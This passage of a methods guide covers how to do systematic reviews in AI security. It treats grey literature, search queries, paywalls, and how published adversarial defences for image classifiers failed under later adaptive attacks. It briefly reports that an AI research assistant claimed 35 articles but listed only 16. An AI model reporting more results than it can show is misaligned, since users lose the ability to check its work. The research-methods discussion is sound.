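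A search for rejected papers should include withdrawn ones. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,063 of the 18,906 ICLR 2026 submissions that went to referees (27%) before a decision. Some may have withdrawn because a referee had found an attack that broke their defence, so the referees' comments are worth reading, although a suggestion that an attack might work is not evidence that it does.

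The rejected papers on OpenReview are not a fair sample of all rejected papers. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they had avoided conferences that release rejected submissions. More than half of this group cited the risk that referees at a later conference would hold the rejection against them. Authors who doubt their results may be especially likely to avoid these conferences, in which case ICLR's record contains too few failures.

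Another difficulty is that OpenReview doesn't preserve the PDF that ICLR referees first saw, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). A systematic reviewer may therefore read a referee's comment about a weak test alongside a version in which the authors have already replaced it. An arXiv copy from before the submission deadline can help, if there is one.

### Queries that find failures

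Many search queries describe only the method under study. For example, in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that work with tables of data, the reviewers searched for "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example" together with "tabular data", and left out titles containing "survey" or "review". They then excluded papers that were mainly about defences or that tested robustness with established attacks, which left 53 papers. These rules suited a catalogue of new attacks, but in a review of defences they would remove many papers that re-test earlier results.

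A reviewer of defences like the student's filter could run two searches and combine the results:

```
Search 1: defences of this type
("adversarial example*" OR "adversarial attack*" OR "evasion attack*")
AND (blur* OR smooth* OR filter* OR denois* OR "input transformation*")

Search 2: failures and refutations of any defence
("adversarial example*" OR "adversarial attack*" OR "evasion attack*")
AND (defen* OR robust*)
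AND ("adaptive attack*" OR "false sense" OR circumvent* OR bypass*
     OR broken OR ineffective OR "re-evaluat*" OR reproduc*
     OR replicat* OR "negative result*")
```

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "defen*" finds both "defence" and "defense". Search 1 contains no words about the outcome, so it can find a failure with a neutral title such as "A study of blurring". Search 2 leaves out blurring because a paper that breaks many defences may not name each type in its abstract. It would find *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which Search 1 would probably miss. Search 2 also leaves out "fail" because researchers who propose new defences so often write that earlier ones fail. Databases accept different syntax, so the reviewer has to adapt the queries and keep a copy of each version.

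*Assessing the risk of bias in choice of search sources* (Konno and Pullin, 2020) recommends testing a search before using it. The reviewer lists known relevant studies, including grey literature, and checks how many the search finds. Mohus and Li did this with their 13 papers. For AI security, the list should include some failed defences and refutations, because a query can find every well-known success and still miss most failures.

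Wider searches take longer to screen. At 30 seconds a record, one person would need about 23 hours to screen the results of the query Mohus and Li chose, and about 1,000 hours for the results of their widest query.

### Following citations

Backward citation searching means checking the reference lists of selected papers, which leads to older work. Forward citation searching means looking up later papers that cite the selected ones. Researchers call the combination snowballing. A forward search from a 2019 paper on a blurring defence might lead to a 2021 paper describing an attack that broke it, and a backward search from the 2021 paper might lead to other defences that failed in the same way. The reviewer repeats the process with each newly selected paper until a round adds nothing relevant.

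Citation searching finds papers whose authors use unexpected words. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of software that sorts security alerts, it added 27 records that the database queries had missed. Citation searching can't find a thesis that nobody cites and that doesn't cite any of the selected papers. It also favours widely cited work, so it should supplement the database search. Forward searching, which finds later papers that cite a selected paper, is especially useful for finding re-tests, because researchers who break a defence normally cite the paper that proposed it.

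### Reviews that accept only peer-reviewed work

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, examined how well image models perform under natural conditions such as noise and bad weather. They searched one index, Compendex, and excluded work that had not passed peer review. They acknowledge that researchers in the field often release studies as preprints and that the exclusion probably biased their selection, but argue that the remaining papers still let them identify the main themes. That argument is reasonable for a list of methods, which needs only one paper on each, but not for an estimate of how often the methods work, which depends on how many failures are missing from the reviewed papers.

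Some reviewers make exceptions to the requirement for peer review. In *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification*, McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2022) surveyed attacks and defences for machine learning in cybersecurity, including network intrusion detection. They generally excluded papers that had not passed peer review but kept those they considered significant. Because they recognised the risk of subjective bias, they had co-authors check the choices. Even so, reviewers are more likely to consider a well-known attack significant than a failed defence by an unknown student.

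Restricting a review to peer-reviewed papers also removes evidence from practice. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) surveys tools that look for weaknesses in software and concentrates on peer-reviewed papers. The reviewers note that this excluded blog posts, technical reports and tool documentation, which may describe how such tools perform in real use. They also warn that publication bias may lead their survey to overstate how well the tools work, but readers don't know by how much.

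### The case for the rule

Preprints may contain errors that a referee would have noticed, and grey literature takes time to find and assess. The same study may also appear as a preprint, a workshop paper, a conference paper and a thesis chapter, and a reviewer who counts all four gives it four times its proper weight. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the risk of double counting and a newer concern, that people could use AI to produce large numbers of fake studies. In its sample, 31% of meta-analyses included unpublished studies. The share was about two-thirds in psychology and in business and economics, but under a fifth in medicine.

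However, peer review is an imperfect filter. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes attacks that broke thirteen defences, all of which had appeared at major machine-learning conferences. Rejection is also weak evidence against a paper whose scores were close to the threshold. *Bias at the Borderline* identifies 10,416 such ICLR submissions, of which the conference accepted 4,922 and rejected 5,494. A rule that admits only peer-reviewed papers would keep the accepted submissions and discard the rejected ones, although referees had given both groups similar scores.

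### What other fields have measured

Environmental scientists and medical researchers have measured how leaving out less accessible work affects a meta-analysis. Konno and Pullin took 137 environmental meta-analyses based on searches of several kinds of source, and checked which of the 9,388 underlying studies were in widely used indexes. Of these studies, 1,293 came from grey literature or unpublished data. For 100 of the 137 meta-analyses, Web of Science alone lacked at least one study. Adding six other platforms reduced the number of affected meta-analyses to 80, but the seven platforms together still lacked 98% of the grey literature and unpublished data.

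In 78 of those 80 meta-analyses, Konno and Pullin could recalculate the average effect from the indexed studies alone. It became larger in 46, smaller in 28 and changed direction in four. They also removed the same share of studies at random, 1,000 times for each meta-analysis. This changed the averages less than removing the non-indexed studies did, which suggests that the non-indexed studies differed systematically from the rest.

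Their best-known figure, 35%, comes from a smaller comparison. They chose one meta-analysis from each article, favouring those with many studies both inside and outside the indexes, and tested whether the two groups of studies had different mean effects. The difference was statistically significant in 7 of 20 meta-analyses for the seven platforms (35%) and in 10 of 29 for Web of Science alone. With 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure is about 18% to 57%. The comparison leaves out meta-analyses with no studies outside the indexes, so the share among all environmental meta-analyses is probably lower than 35%.

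McAuley, Pham and colleagues (2000), in *Does the inclusion of grey literature influence estimates of intervention effectiveness*, randomly sampled 135 meta-analyses of medical trials. Of the 115 they could use, 38 (33%) included grey literature. For those of the 38 that met their criteria, they recalculated the results without the grey literature. Published trials showed treatment effects about 15% larger than grey ones (ratio of odds ratios 1.15, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.28). An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment.

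Removing grey literature changed the estimate by at least 10% in 14 of the 41 meta-analyses that McAuley and colleagues recalculated, and the treatment effect then looked stronger in nine of those 14. Conference abstracts gave almost the same results as full publications, with a ratio of 1.02, so the difference came mainly from other kinds of grey literature. *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles* (Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues, 2017) has further details.

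Schmucker and colleagues combined evidence from seven projects of this kind, covering 187 medical meta-analyses. Only two projects found significantly larger effects in published work. One was by McAuley and colleagues. The other covered 60 meta-analyses and found the difference only in obstetrics and gynaecology. In 72% of those 60, removing grey literature changed the result by less than 5%. In a third project, researchers added unpublished data from the US drug regulator to 42 meta-analyses. The estimated effect fell in 46% of them and rose in another 46%.

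Schmucker and colleagues conclude that leaving out such data causes overestimates in only a minority of reviews, and advise reviewers to weigh the time and cost of finding the data. They also say the evidence is too sparse to settle how much the data matter. They did not check whether the searches behind the seven projects were complete. If those searches missed many unpublished failures, adding the few they found would change little. They also cite a comparison of antidepressant trials in which selective publication made the estimated effect nearly a third larger.

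### Why the measurements differ

The figures look less contradictory once we separate the gap between published and grey studies from the change in the overall average. Suppose published studies have a mean result $P$, grey studies have a mean $G$, and grey studies make up a share $g$ of the evidence. Leaving out the grey studies changes the average by

$$P-\big[(1-g)P+gG\big]=g(P-G)$$

If defences succeed in 80% of published studies and 50% of grey ones, leaving out the grey studies raises the average success rate by 1.5 percentage points when they make up 5% of the evidence, and by 10 points when they make up a third.

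McAuley and colleagues estimate that excluding grey literature overestimates effects by 12% on average, but that is close to the whole gap between published and grey trials. Grey trials made up 102 of their 467 trials (22%), so if every trial counted equally, a 15% gap would change the overall result by only about 3%. This is consistent with the small changes in most of the meta-analyses that Schmucker and colleagues describe.

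The studies also define missing evidence differently. McAuley and colleagues compared published trials with trials from the grey literature. Konno and Pullin included published articles that the indexes lacked, and 99% of these were in languages other than English, so their result partly reflects the language of publication.

### How far this applies to computing

The closest evidence from computing comes from software engineering. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) examined nine reviews that combined grey and peer-reviewed sources. Grey literature made up between 22% and 91% of the sources, depending on the review. One review identified 24 types of risk for companies that use DevOps, which combines developing software with running it. Nine types appeared only in grey literature, eight only in peer-reviewed work and seven in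 both. In another review, 38 of 42 guidelines for designing Android apps came from grey literature.

These reviews would have lost many findings without grey literature, but this doesn't show that the findings were correct, and many came from blog posts. A reviewer of defences also needs a comparison of success rates, which Kamei and colleagues didn't make. The medical and environmental percentages can't replace that comparison, because AI security may have a different share of grey literature and a different gap between grey and published work.

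The formula helps a reviewer decide where to look. Preprints are a large share of the AI security literature, but many are early versions of papers that conferences later accept, so their results may be close to those of published papers. Theses and rejected submissions are fewer, but they may contain more failures. A reviewer who adds only arXiv could therefore collect hundreds of extra papers and see little change in the success rate, while most failures remain missing.

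Searching only in English may also miss relevant studies. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* excluded studies that were not in English and acknowledges that it probably missed some Japanese, Chinese and European work. ETO's figures show how much Chinese organisations contribute to the English-language literature alone. A colleague who can search Chinese databases may add more new evidence than another English-language index would.

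### Including preprints and labelling them

A workable compromise is to include preprints and other grey literature, label each study by its publication status, and report the results with and without the studies that have not passed peer review. Useful labels include accepted paper, workshop paper, rejected or withdrawn submission, preprint, thesis and company report. A recent preprint may still be under review, so its label should not imply that a conference has rejected it. The reviewer should group all versions of a study, count it once under its most formal version, and check the earlier versions for results missing from later ones.

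In a hypothetical review of 40 peer-reviewed papers and 20 other studies, 32 of the papers (80%) and 10 of the other studies (50%) report a successful defence. Including the other studies lowers the overall success rate from 80% to 70%. The reviewer should report both figures and investigate why they differ. Referees may have rejected sound studies of defences that failed, or the researchers behind the unreviewed studies may have built their defences badly. Comparing only studies that used an adaptive attack would reduce the difference in test quality, but it would leave fewer studies.

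Scoring each paper's quality is fairer than treating peer review as a measure of quality. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 85 papers on AI systems that can take actions such as running programs. The reviewers scored the papers from 0 to 5 on four criteria. The average was 4.1 for a clear threat model and 2.9 for relevance to real-world use. Scores like these let a reviewer give less weight to a weak preprint without excluding a careful one.

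The reviewer can also limit which claims each type of source may support. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the use of AI in writing and refereeing papers, accepted official policy documents as evidence of what institutions had announced, but not as evidence that the policies worked unless data supported this. Similarly, a system card is good evidence that a company reported a test result, but it can't establish that the model resists attacks the company didn't try.

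Reviewers with little time can sensibly add ICLR's rejected and withdrawn submissions first, because the papers and referees' comments are free and in one place. They can then run citation searches from the main defence papers. Searching thesis catalogues and writing to researchers usually take longer per study found, so they are easier to justify when the review's conclusion depends on how many defences failed.

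## Obtaining full texts: what paywalls remove

After the search and a first screening of titles and abstracts, the reviewer needs the full text of every paper that might be relevant, because the result that matters may appear only there, like the 3% in a table of the doctoral student's paper. Some links lead to the paper, and others lead to a paywall. One review in AI security documented in unusual detail the papers it lost to paywalls, so we can work out how far those papers might have changed its findings.

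### 410 missing reports

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* reviews defences that use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces fake data and another learns to spot it. Defenders use GANs, for instance, to create extra examples of rare attacks or to learn what normal network traffic looks like so that a detector can flag anything unusual. The 2026 revision covers peer-reviewed work from January 2021 to June 2026.

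The reviewers screened 10,734 titles and abstracts and then sought 718 full reports. They did not obtain 410 of them (57.1%). They assessed the other 308, excluded 42 and kept 266. They then added 23 papers from reference lists, for a total of 289.

The reviewers found all 410 missing reports through Scopus, which they added when they revised the review. Scopus is only an index, so readers have to get the papers elsewhere. Of the 718 reports the reviewers sought, 624 came from Scopus, and they obtained 214 of these (34%). Their other five sources were publishers' own platforms, and they obtained all 94 reports from those. Without Scopus, they would have had no missing reports, but their database searches would have produced 63 included papers instead of 266. A low number of missing reports may therefore only mean that reviewers searched where they already had access.

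The reviewers recorded why each of the 410 reports was missing, but not always precisely. For 323, they used a single code that covered paywalls, pages with only bibliographic details, and offers to request a copy. They recorded no specific reason for 34. For 25 they found only bibliographic details or a preview, and for 22 they could not locate a complete report. Five reports were available only by request, and one could be either requested or bought. Paywalls were probably the main obstacle, but the combined code does not show how many of the reports the reviewers could have obtained by paying.

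Although the codes for 329 reports mention requesting a copy, the reviewers did not systematically write to authors or formally use interlibrary loan, in which one library gets a paper from another. They acknowledge both omissions and say that bias from the missing reports remains possible. Nobody knows how many reports these steps would have recovered.

The reviewers who could not obtain 410 reports required a complete full text for eligibility, as did Mohus and Li, who excluded papers that were "not available". Under this rule, they could have called the missing reports ineligible and presented the remaining papers as the whole literature. Instead, they counted the missing reports separately and recorded their eligibility as unknown.

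### Recent papers were the hardest to obtain

The number of missing reports rose steeply in the last two years of the review.

| Year | Reports not obtained | Papers included from Scopus | Share not obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 27 | 19 | 59% |
| 2022 | 34 | 32 | 52% |
| 2023 | 53 | 40 | 57% |
| 2024 | 74 | 49 | 60% |
| 2025 | 132 | 50 | 73% |
| 2026 (January to June) | 90 | 13 | 87% |

The last column doesn't account for the 11 Scopus reports that the reviewers read and excluded, so it slightly overstates the losses. One possible reason for the rise is that free copies often appear late, because some publishers open their articles after a delay and some authors take months to post their own copies.

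These losses affect how fast the field appears to be growing. The reviewers included 75 papers from 2024 and 73 from 2025, so research on GAN defences appears to have levelled off. But they couldn't obtain 74 reports from 2024 and 132 from 2025. If even 5% of the missing reports from each year were eligible, there were more eligible papers in 2025 than in 2024. If 95% were eligible, the totals were about 145 and 198, and the field was still growing quickly.

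More than half of the Scopus reports were missing even for 2021, so waiting a few years would not have solved the reviewers' problem.

### How far the missing reports could move a result

One of the review's main findings is that 200 of the 289 papers (69.2%) focus on detecting threats or anomalies. The missing reports outnumber the included ones, so the share among all eligible papers could be quite different.

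Suppose that $x$ of the $n$ included papers have some property, and that $m$ reports are missing. If every missing report is eligible, the true share must lie in this range:

$$\frac{x}{n+m} \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; \frac{x+m}{n+m}$$

The lower limit is the share if no missing report has the property, and the upper limit is the share if all of them do. With $x=200$, $n=289$ and $m=410$, the share of detection papers lies between 28.6% and 87.3%. This is the widest possible range, and excluding any missing report that turns out to be ineligible would narrow it.

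A less extreme scenario assumes that the missing reports would be eligible at the same rate as those the reviewers obtained from Scopus, of which they included 203 of 214 (95%). About 389 of the missing reports would then be eligible, for a total of 678 papers. The range hardly changes (29.5% to 86.9%) because its width comes mainly from not knowing what the missing eligible papers are about.

We can narrow the range only by making assumptions about the missing papers. If half of the 389 were about detection, the overall share would be 58%, and if 90% were, it would be 81%. The share would fall below half only if fewer than 36% were about detection, roughly half the rate among the included papers. It is therefore fairly safe to say that most papers on GAN defences concern detection, but the 69.2% figure is much less certain than its decimal place suggests.

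The reviewers reasonably declined to extrapolate from the 214 Scopus reports they obtained, because the 410 they did not obtain may differ. A reviewer can still calculate the widest range without assuming that the missing reports resemble the others.

Missing papers can overturn a finding that something does not exist more easily than a finding about a majority. None of the 289 included papers tested a defence in sustained real-world use, but a single such test among the 410 missing papers would overturn that result for the literature as a whole. Finding none in 289 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so if the missing papers resemble the included ones, up to about four of them could contain such a test.

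Checks on the papers the reviewers obtained can't show how the missing ones would have affected the results. The reviewers repeated their classification using only the 231 papers with original experiments, and none of the shares they compared changed by more than 2.28 percentage points. They point out that this stability is not evidence about the 410 missing reports. A second reviewer also reassessed 62 of the 308 full texts and agreed with the first on 60 of them.

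The missing reports mainly affect the review's account of what researchers study and how carefully they test it. They did not distort an estimate of how well GAN defences work, because the reviewers didn't make one. The reviewers examined 150 possible comparisons between studies and found none in which the researchers had divided and prepared the data in the same way.

### Lost coverage and bias

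A paywall always reduces a review's coverage, but it biases a finding only if the missing papers differ from the obtained ones on the question being studied. As with grey literature, the error is the share of papers missing multiplied by that difference. A difference of 10 percentage points shifts the result by almost 6 points if 57% of eligible papers are missing, as in the scenario above, but by only 1 point if 10% are missing.

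The same missing papers can bias one finding while barely affecting another. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* included 231 experimental studies, of which 17 (7.4%) had public code, data or other materials. Researchers who share their code may also be more likely to post a free copy of their paper. If so, the rate would be even lower among the missing papers, and 7.4% would be too high for the field as a whole. Access seems less likely to depend on which type of GAN the researchers used, so the missing papers would probably have less effect on findings about GAN types.

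Excluding paywalled papers could make defences look either less or more successful than they are. Re-tests that overturn a defence often appear at large conferences with free proceedings, while the original claim may be in a subscription journal, so a reviewer limited to free papers would collect too many failures. But an unremarkable study of a failed defence may appear in a minor subscription journal, with no free copy posted elsewhere. Losing such studies would make defences look too successful.

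No published study seems to have compared the results in open and paywalled AI security papers, so neither argument has been tested. The closest evidence concerns other research on AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It examined how far the tested models lagged behind the best available ones, and whether the papers drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models.

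Paywalls and licences meant that Gringras and Salahshoor could attempt to extract the full text of only 4,766 papers (25.7%). This sample was skewed towards medicine, which accounted for 50.4% of it but 28.4% of the remaining papers. Only 4.0% of the sample fell outside the five named fields, compared with 49.8% of the remaining papers. Papers from 2026 were again less likely to be available.

Despite these differences, the abstracts in both groups were similar. General conclusions about AI appeared in 40.6% of the abstracts of available papers and 42.8% of the others. Few abstracts in either group stated when the researchers had run the test (3.0% and 2.6%). Gringras and Salahshoor conclude that their finding about general claims doesn't depend on which papers they could open.

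This is mildly reassuring about how authors present their work, but comparing abstracts can't show whether the results differ. The two groups also covered very different subjects. If medical authors make general claims at a different rate from others, a real difference between open and closed papers within medicine could disappear from the overall percentages. A reviewer of AI security would have to compare papers on similar subjects, for instance by checking how often open and closed papers on the same type of defence report an adaptive attack.

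### What the abstract leaves out

Reviewers who cannot get the full text may use the abstract instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor show how much detail this can lose. Some language models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering, and using it can strongly affect their performance. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with such a mode, 23 (2.2%) stated whether the researchers had switched it on. Of 524 full texts, 111 (21.2%) did so. The two sets of papers are not identical, but the nearly tenfold difference suggests that abstracts often omit this detail even when the full text reports it.

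Missing details can also affect the main result. In the full audit, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, on an index that combines many capability tests. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't have test dates for most papers, so they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers whose full text contained a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The assumption may explain part of the difference, but researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models, so the smaller figure isn't simply a correction of the larger one.

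The abstract of a security paper might report that a defence "maintains 68% accuracy under attack" but leave the attack, the value of $\epsilon$ and the attacker's knowledge to the methods section. A reviewer who can read only the abstract can record that the paper exists and what kind of defence it describes, but can't establish that the defence works without knowing how hard the researchers tried to break it.

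### Which publishers are open

Much of the best-known research in AI security is free to read. The organisers of USENIX Security, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR put the conference papers online for free. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs another leading security conference, announced that everything in its Digital Library would be free to read from January 2026. MDPI publishes open-access journals. IEEE, Elsevier and Springer publish both free and subscription articles, so a reviewer has to check each one.

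The damage from paywalls depends on the subject. A reviewer of attacks on image classifiers or chatbots will find many of the central papers in free conference proceedings or on arXiv. Research on detecting intrusions and fraud appears more often in journals. Of the 289 papers in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, 234 (81%) were journal articles. That review lost 57% of reports. Reviews of similar subjects could also lose many, but the figure would be a poor forecast for a review of attacks on chatbots.

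### Getting the papers

It makes sense to begin with routes that are quick and free, and to keep payment for last.

1. **The publisher's page.** The reviewer follows the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier, and signs in through a library if the page asks for payment. A colleague at another university may have a subscription that the reviewer's own library lacks.
2. **A free copy elsewhere.** Authors often post papers on arXiv, their own websites or their university's repository. Searching for the exact title usually finds these copies, and free tools such as Unpaywall can look them up by DOI.
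3. **A message to the author.** The reviewer can ask for the paper and, in the same message, whether the authors ran tests that they left out. If the first address no longer works, a co-author may reply.
4. **Interlibrary loan.** This can take days or weeks, and some libraries charge for it, but it doesn't depend on the author's goodwill.
5. **Purchase.** Some publishers also offer temporary access at a lower price, which is enough if the reviewer can record the results at once.

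The risk of the second route is that a preprint can differ from the final paper. The doctoral student might post a preprint that reports only the 68%, then add the adaptive attack and the 3% when a referee demands it. A reviewer who reads the preprint would record a success that the final paper contradicts. It is also possible that the preprint reports the 3% and the final paper drops it.

A preprint is normally enough to decide whether a paper is relevant. Before copying numbers from it, the reviewer should compare its abstract with the publisher's, which is usually free to read. If the reported accuracy, datasets or attacks differ, the final text is worth borrowing or buying. If they match, the reviewer can use the preprint but should record which version the numbers came from, since the tables may still differ.

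A rule that excludes preprints need not rule out free copies of published papers from authors' websites. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* covers only peer-reviewed, formally published work. A paywalled journal article meets that condition whether the reviewer reads the publisher's copy or the author's. The protocol should specify in advance which copies the reviewer may use, so that nobody has to decide case by case after seeing the results.

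### What the papers cost, and when a sample is enough

*The proportion of articles behind paywalls* (Bobrowska, Davies and colleagues) reports what the paywalled articles in three reviews of health research would have cost to buy. In a systematic review of inherited high cholesterol, 13 of 54 articles (24%) were paywalled and would have cost £320. In a review of new uses for existing drugs, 46 of 151 (30%) were paywalled and would have cost £1,322. In a rapid review in reproductive health, 72 of 139 (52%) were paywalled and would have cost about £2,700 to £2,800. Journal subscriptions would not have been cheaper for any of the three reviews.

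These totals are roughly £25 to £39 per article. At the same prices, the 410 reports missing from the GAN review would cost about £10,000 to £16,000. Prices in computing may differ, and free copies would reduce the total, but few research groups could spend that much on articles. Bobrowska and colleagues did not examine whether leaving out the paywalled articles would have changed the reviews' conclusions.

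A reviewer who can't afford every missing report can draw a random sample and try hard to obtain all of it. At the prices above, 42 of the 410 reports would cost about £1,000 to £1,600. Suppose that 40 of the 42 are eligible and 28 of those (70%) are about detection. The 95% confidence interval for the share of detection papers among the missing papers is then about 55% to 82%. Combined with the 289 papers already in the review, this puts the overall share between about 61% and 77%, compared with 29.5% to 86.9% without the sample.

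The sample has to be random, and the reviewer has to obtain nearly all of it. The 42 reports that are easiest to get may resemble the papers already in the review more than they resemble the other missing reports. The reviewer should also try to get any paper outside the sample whose abstract mentions an attack on a defence that the review describes as sound. Such a paper should stay out of the calculation, because the reviewer chose it for its likely result.

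Whether to pay for full texts depends on the conclusion the reviewer wants to draw. A reviewer who wants to say only that most papers concern detection could reasonably stop after trying the free routes. There is a stronger reason to pay for the remaining papers if the review will claim that nobody has tested these defences in real use, and the finished review should then list any that are still missing.

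### AI tools that search from outside the paywall

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to find and read papers, and these systems face the same barriers. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes one that plans research, searches the literature and analyses data, and names the limits of open-access literature among its constraints. Users of such a system may assume that it searched everything, since a fluent summary doesn't show which papers the system couldn't open.

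Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured the effect of library access directly. They started from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. The review had identified 102 articles that use the phrase, so they could count exactly how many an AI tool missed.

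Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each searched twice for 102 articles, using identical instructions. Both agents run on the user's computer and can operate its web browser. They had no library login for the first search. Before the second, a researcher signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. Most of the extra articles were in Wiley journals. Of the 62 Wiley articles, Codex found 21 without the login and Claude Code found 12, and each found 53 with it.

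Besides charging for access, websites can also block AI agents from papers that people can read for free. Articles in the journals of the American Meteorological Society become free after one year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there, while Codex, which the site did not block, found eight. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents, in one case with a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

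Indexing also affected what the searches found. Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches the full text, returned 183. One journal puts its articles from before about 2005 online only as scanned images, so a search can't find a phrase inside them. Even with the login, one agent missed 20 of the 102 articles and the other missed 23.

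The login also gave the agents access to Web of Science, so the improvement wasn't entirely due to opening more articles. The task depended unusually heavily on full text, because many of the articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing. Someone reviewing GAN defences can find most relevant papers from their abstracts, so a paywall causes losses later, when the reviewer tries to read the papers. The experiment covered one subject in meteorology and one search per agent under each condition. It is good evidence that access can matter a great deal, but the effect may not be the same size in AI security.

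Al Kalbani and colleagues searched with five AI tools but did not control library access in the same way for each. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. In the review of GAN defences, by contrast, the human reviewers had most trouble with the newest papers. Reviewers should therefore check the missing papers by year instead of assuming that they are mostly old or mostly new.

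The choice of papers can shape an AI-written review in ways that its user doesn't notice. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the same instructions with two different selections from 280 papers on changing food systems, one chosen by the model and the other by the researchers. The selections overlapped by only 20%. The model wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review when given its own selection and a critical one that paid attention to power when given the researchers' selection, though nobody had asked for either slant. Both selections were based on judgement rather than access, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of paywalls, but a selection limited by paywalls could influence a review just as much.

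Al Kalbani and colleagues advise researchers to run AI searches with subscription access and to check where and why a tool was blocked. For a systematic review, the tool should also list every paper it found. In their test, Gemini's research assistant reported 35 articles but listed only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. Even when the researchers gave three tools all 102 articles, the tools correctly picked out the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in substance but misclassified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

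## Recording results: checking each defence against later re-tests

A reviewer who has found and obtained every relevant paper still has to choose which numbers to copy from them. The figure in the paper that introduces a defence is usually too high. Suppose the doctoral student publishes a robust accuracy of 68% for her blurring filter, and two years later another researcher publishes an adaptive attack that brings it down to 3%. A reviewer who reads only the first paper will count a broken defence as a success.

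In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claims 99% and later work reduces that to 80%, others should cite the 80%. This rule only helps if somebody has done the later work and the reviewer can find it.

### Why authors' own figures are too high

Many authors test a new defence with an attack designed for earlier defences and don't adjust its settings, though even minor settings can matter. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a standard attack on 43 defended image models, guiding it with three measures of the model's error. Mean robust accuracy was 54.8% with the most widely used measure, and 50.4% and 50.5% with the other two. An author who used only the most common measure would have overstated robust accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

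The effort put into an attack can greatly change a defence's measured accuracy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence made of several networks trained to differ from one another. Its developers attacked it with ten small adjustments to each image and reported a robust accuracy of 48.4%. The re-testers started from the developers' code and made the adjustments larger, which cut accuracy to 26%. They then increased the number of adjustments to 50, which cut it to 20%, and to 250, which cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack lowered it to 5% and, after some repeats, to 0%. Nearly half of the fall came from the larger adjustments, which take no extra computing time, and most of the rest came from running the same attack for longer.

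Authors may also report only their best run. Training a network involves random choices, so the same defence gives a slightly different robust accuracy each time. If five runs give 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%, an author who publishes only the 54% overstates the average by four percentage points. Re-testing the released model won't correct this, because that model is probably the one from the best run.

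### Re-tests of image defences from 2018 to 2020

The best-documented re-tests concern image classifiers. These re-tests are old, and the defences they cover do not represent current ones, but they are the best evidence of how far a published figure can fall.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine papers from the ICLR 2018 conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with white-box access, except two that came with mathematical proofs. The re-testers kept to each paper's threat model, so they never changed inputs by more than a defence claimed to withstand. They broke six defences completely and one partly. They could not reduce the claims of the other two, which both used adversarial training.

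The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, uses a generative adversarial network to clean up an image before classification. The attack succeeded on 45% of images, which left a robust accuracy of 55%. The re-testers argue that a perfect version of this defence would have had 0% robust accuracy, because the attack failed only where the clean-up was imprecise. A reviewer should still record 55%, because the re-testers measured that figure on the real system.

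*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The re-testers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and took only one when they expected two to fail for the same reason. According to the paper, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of the thirteen original papers included such an attack, but all thirteen defences did worse on re-test than their authors had claimed. The original authors confirmed the new results for twelve defences and did not reply about the thirteenth.

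A reviewer who scored papers on whether they contained an adaptive attack would therefore have passed most of these defences. The score needs to reflect how good the attack was.

The table gives the robust accuracies from both papers for which a direct comparison is possible.

| Defence | Re-tested | Authors' figure | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a coarser coding of pixel values) | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
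| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 2018 | 16% | 15% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
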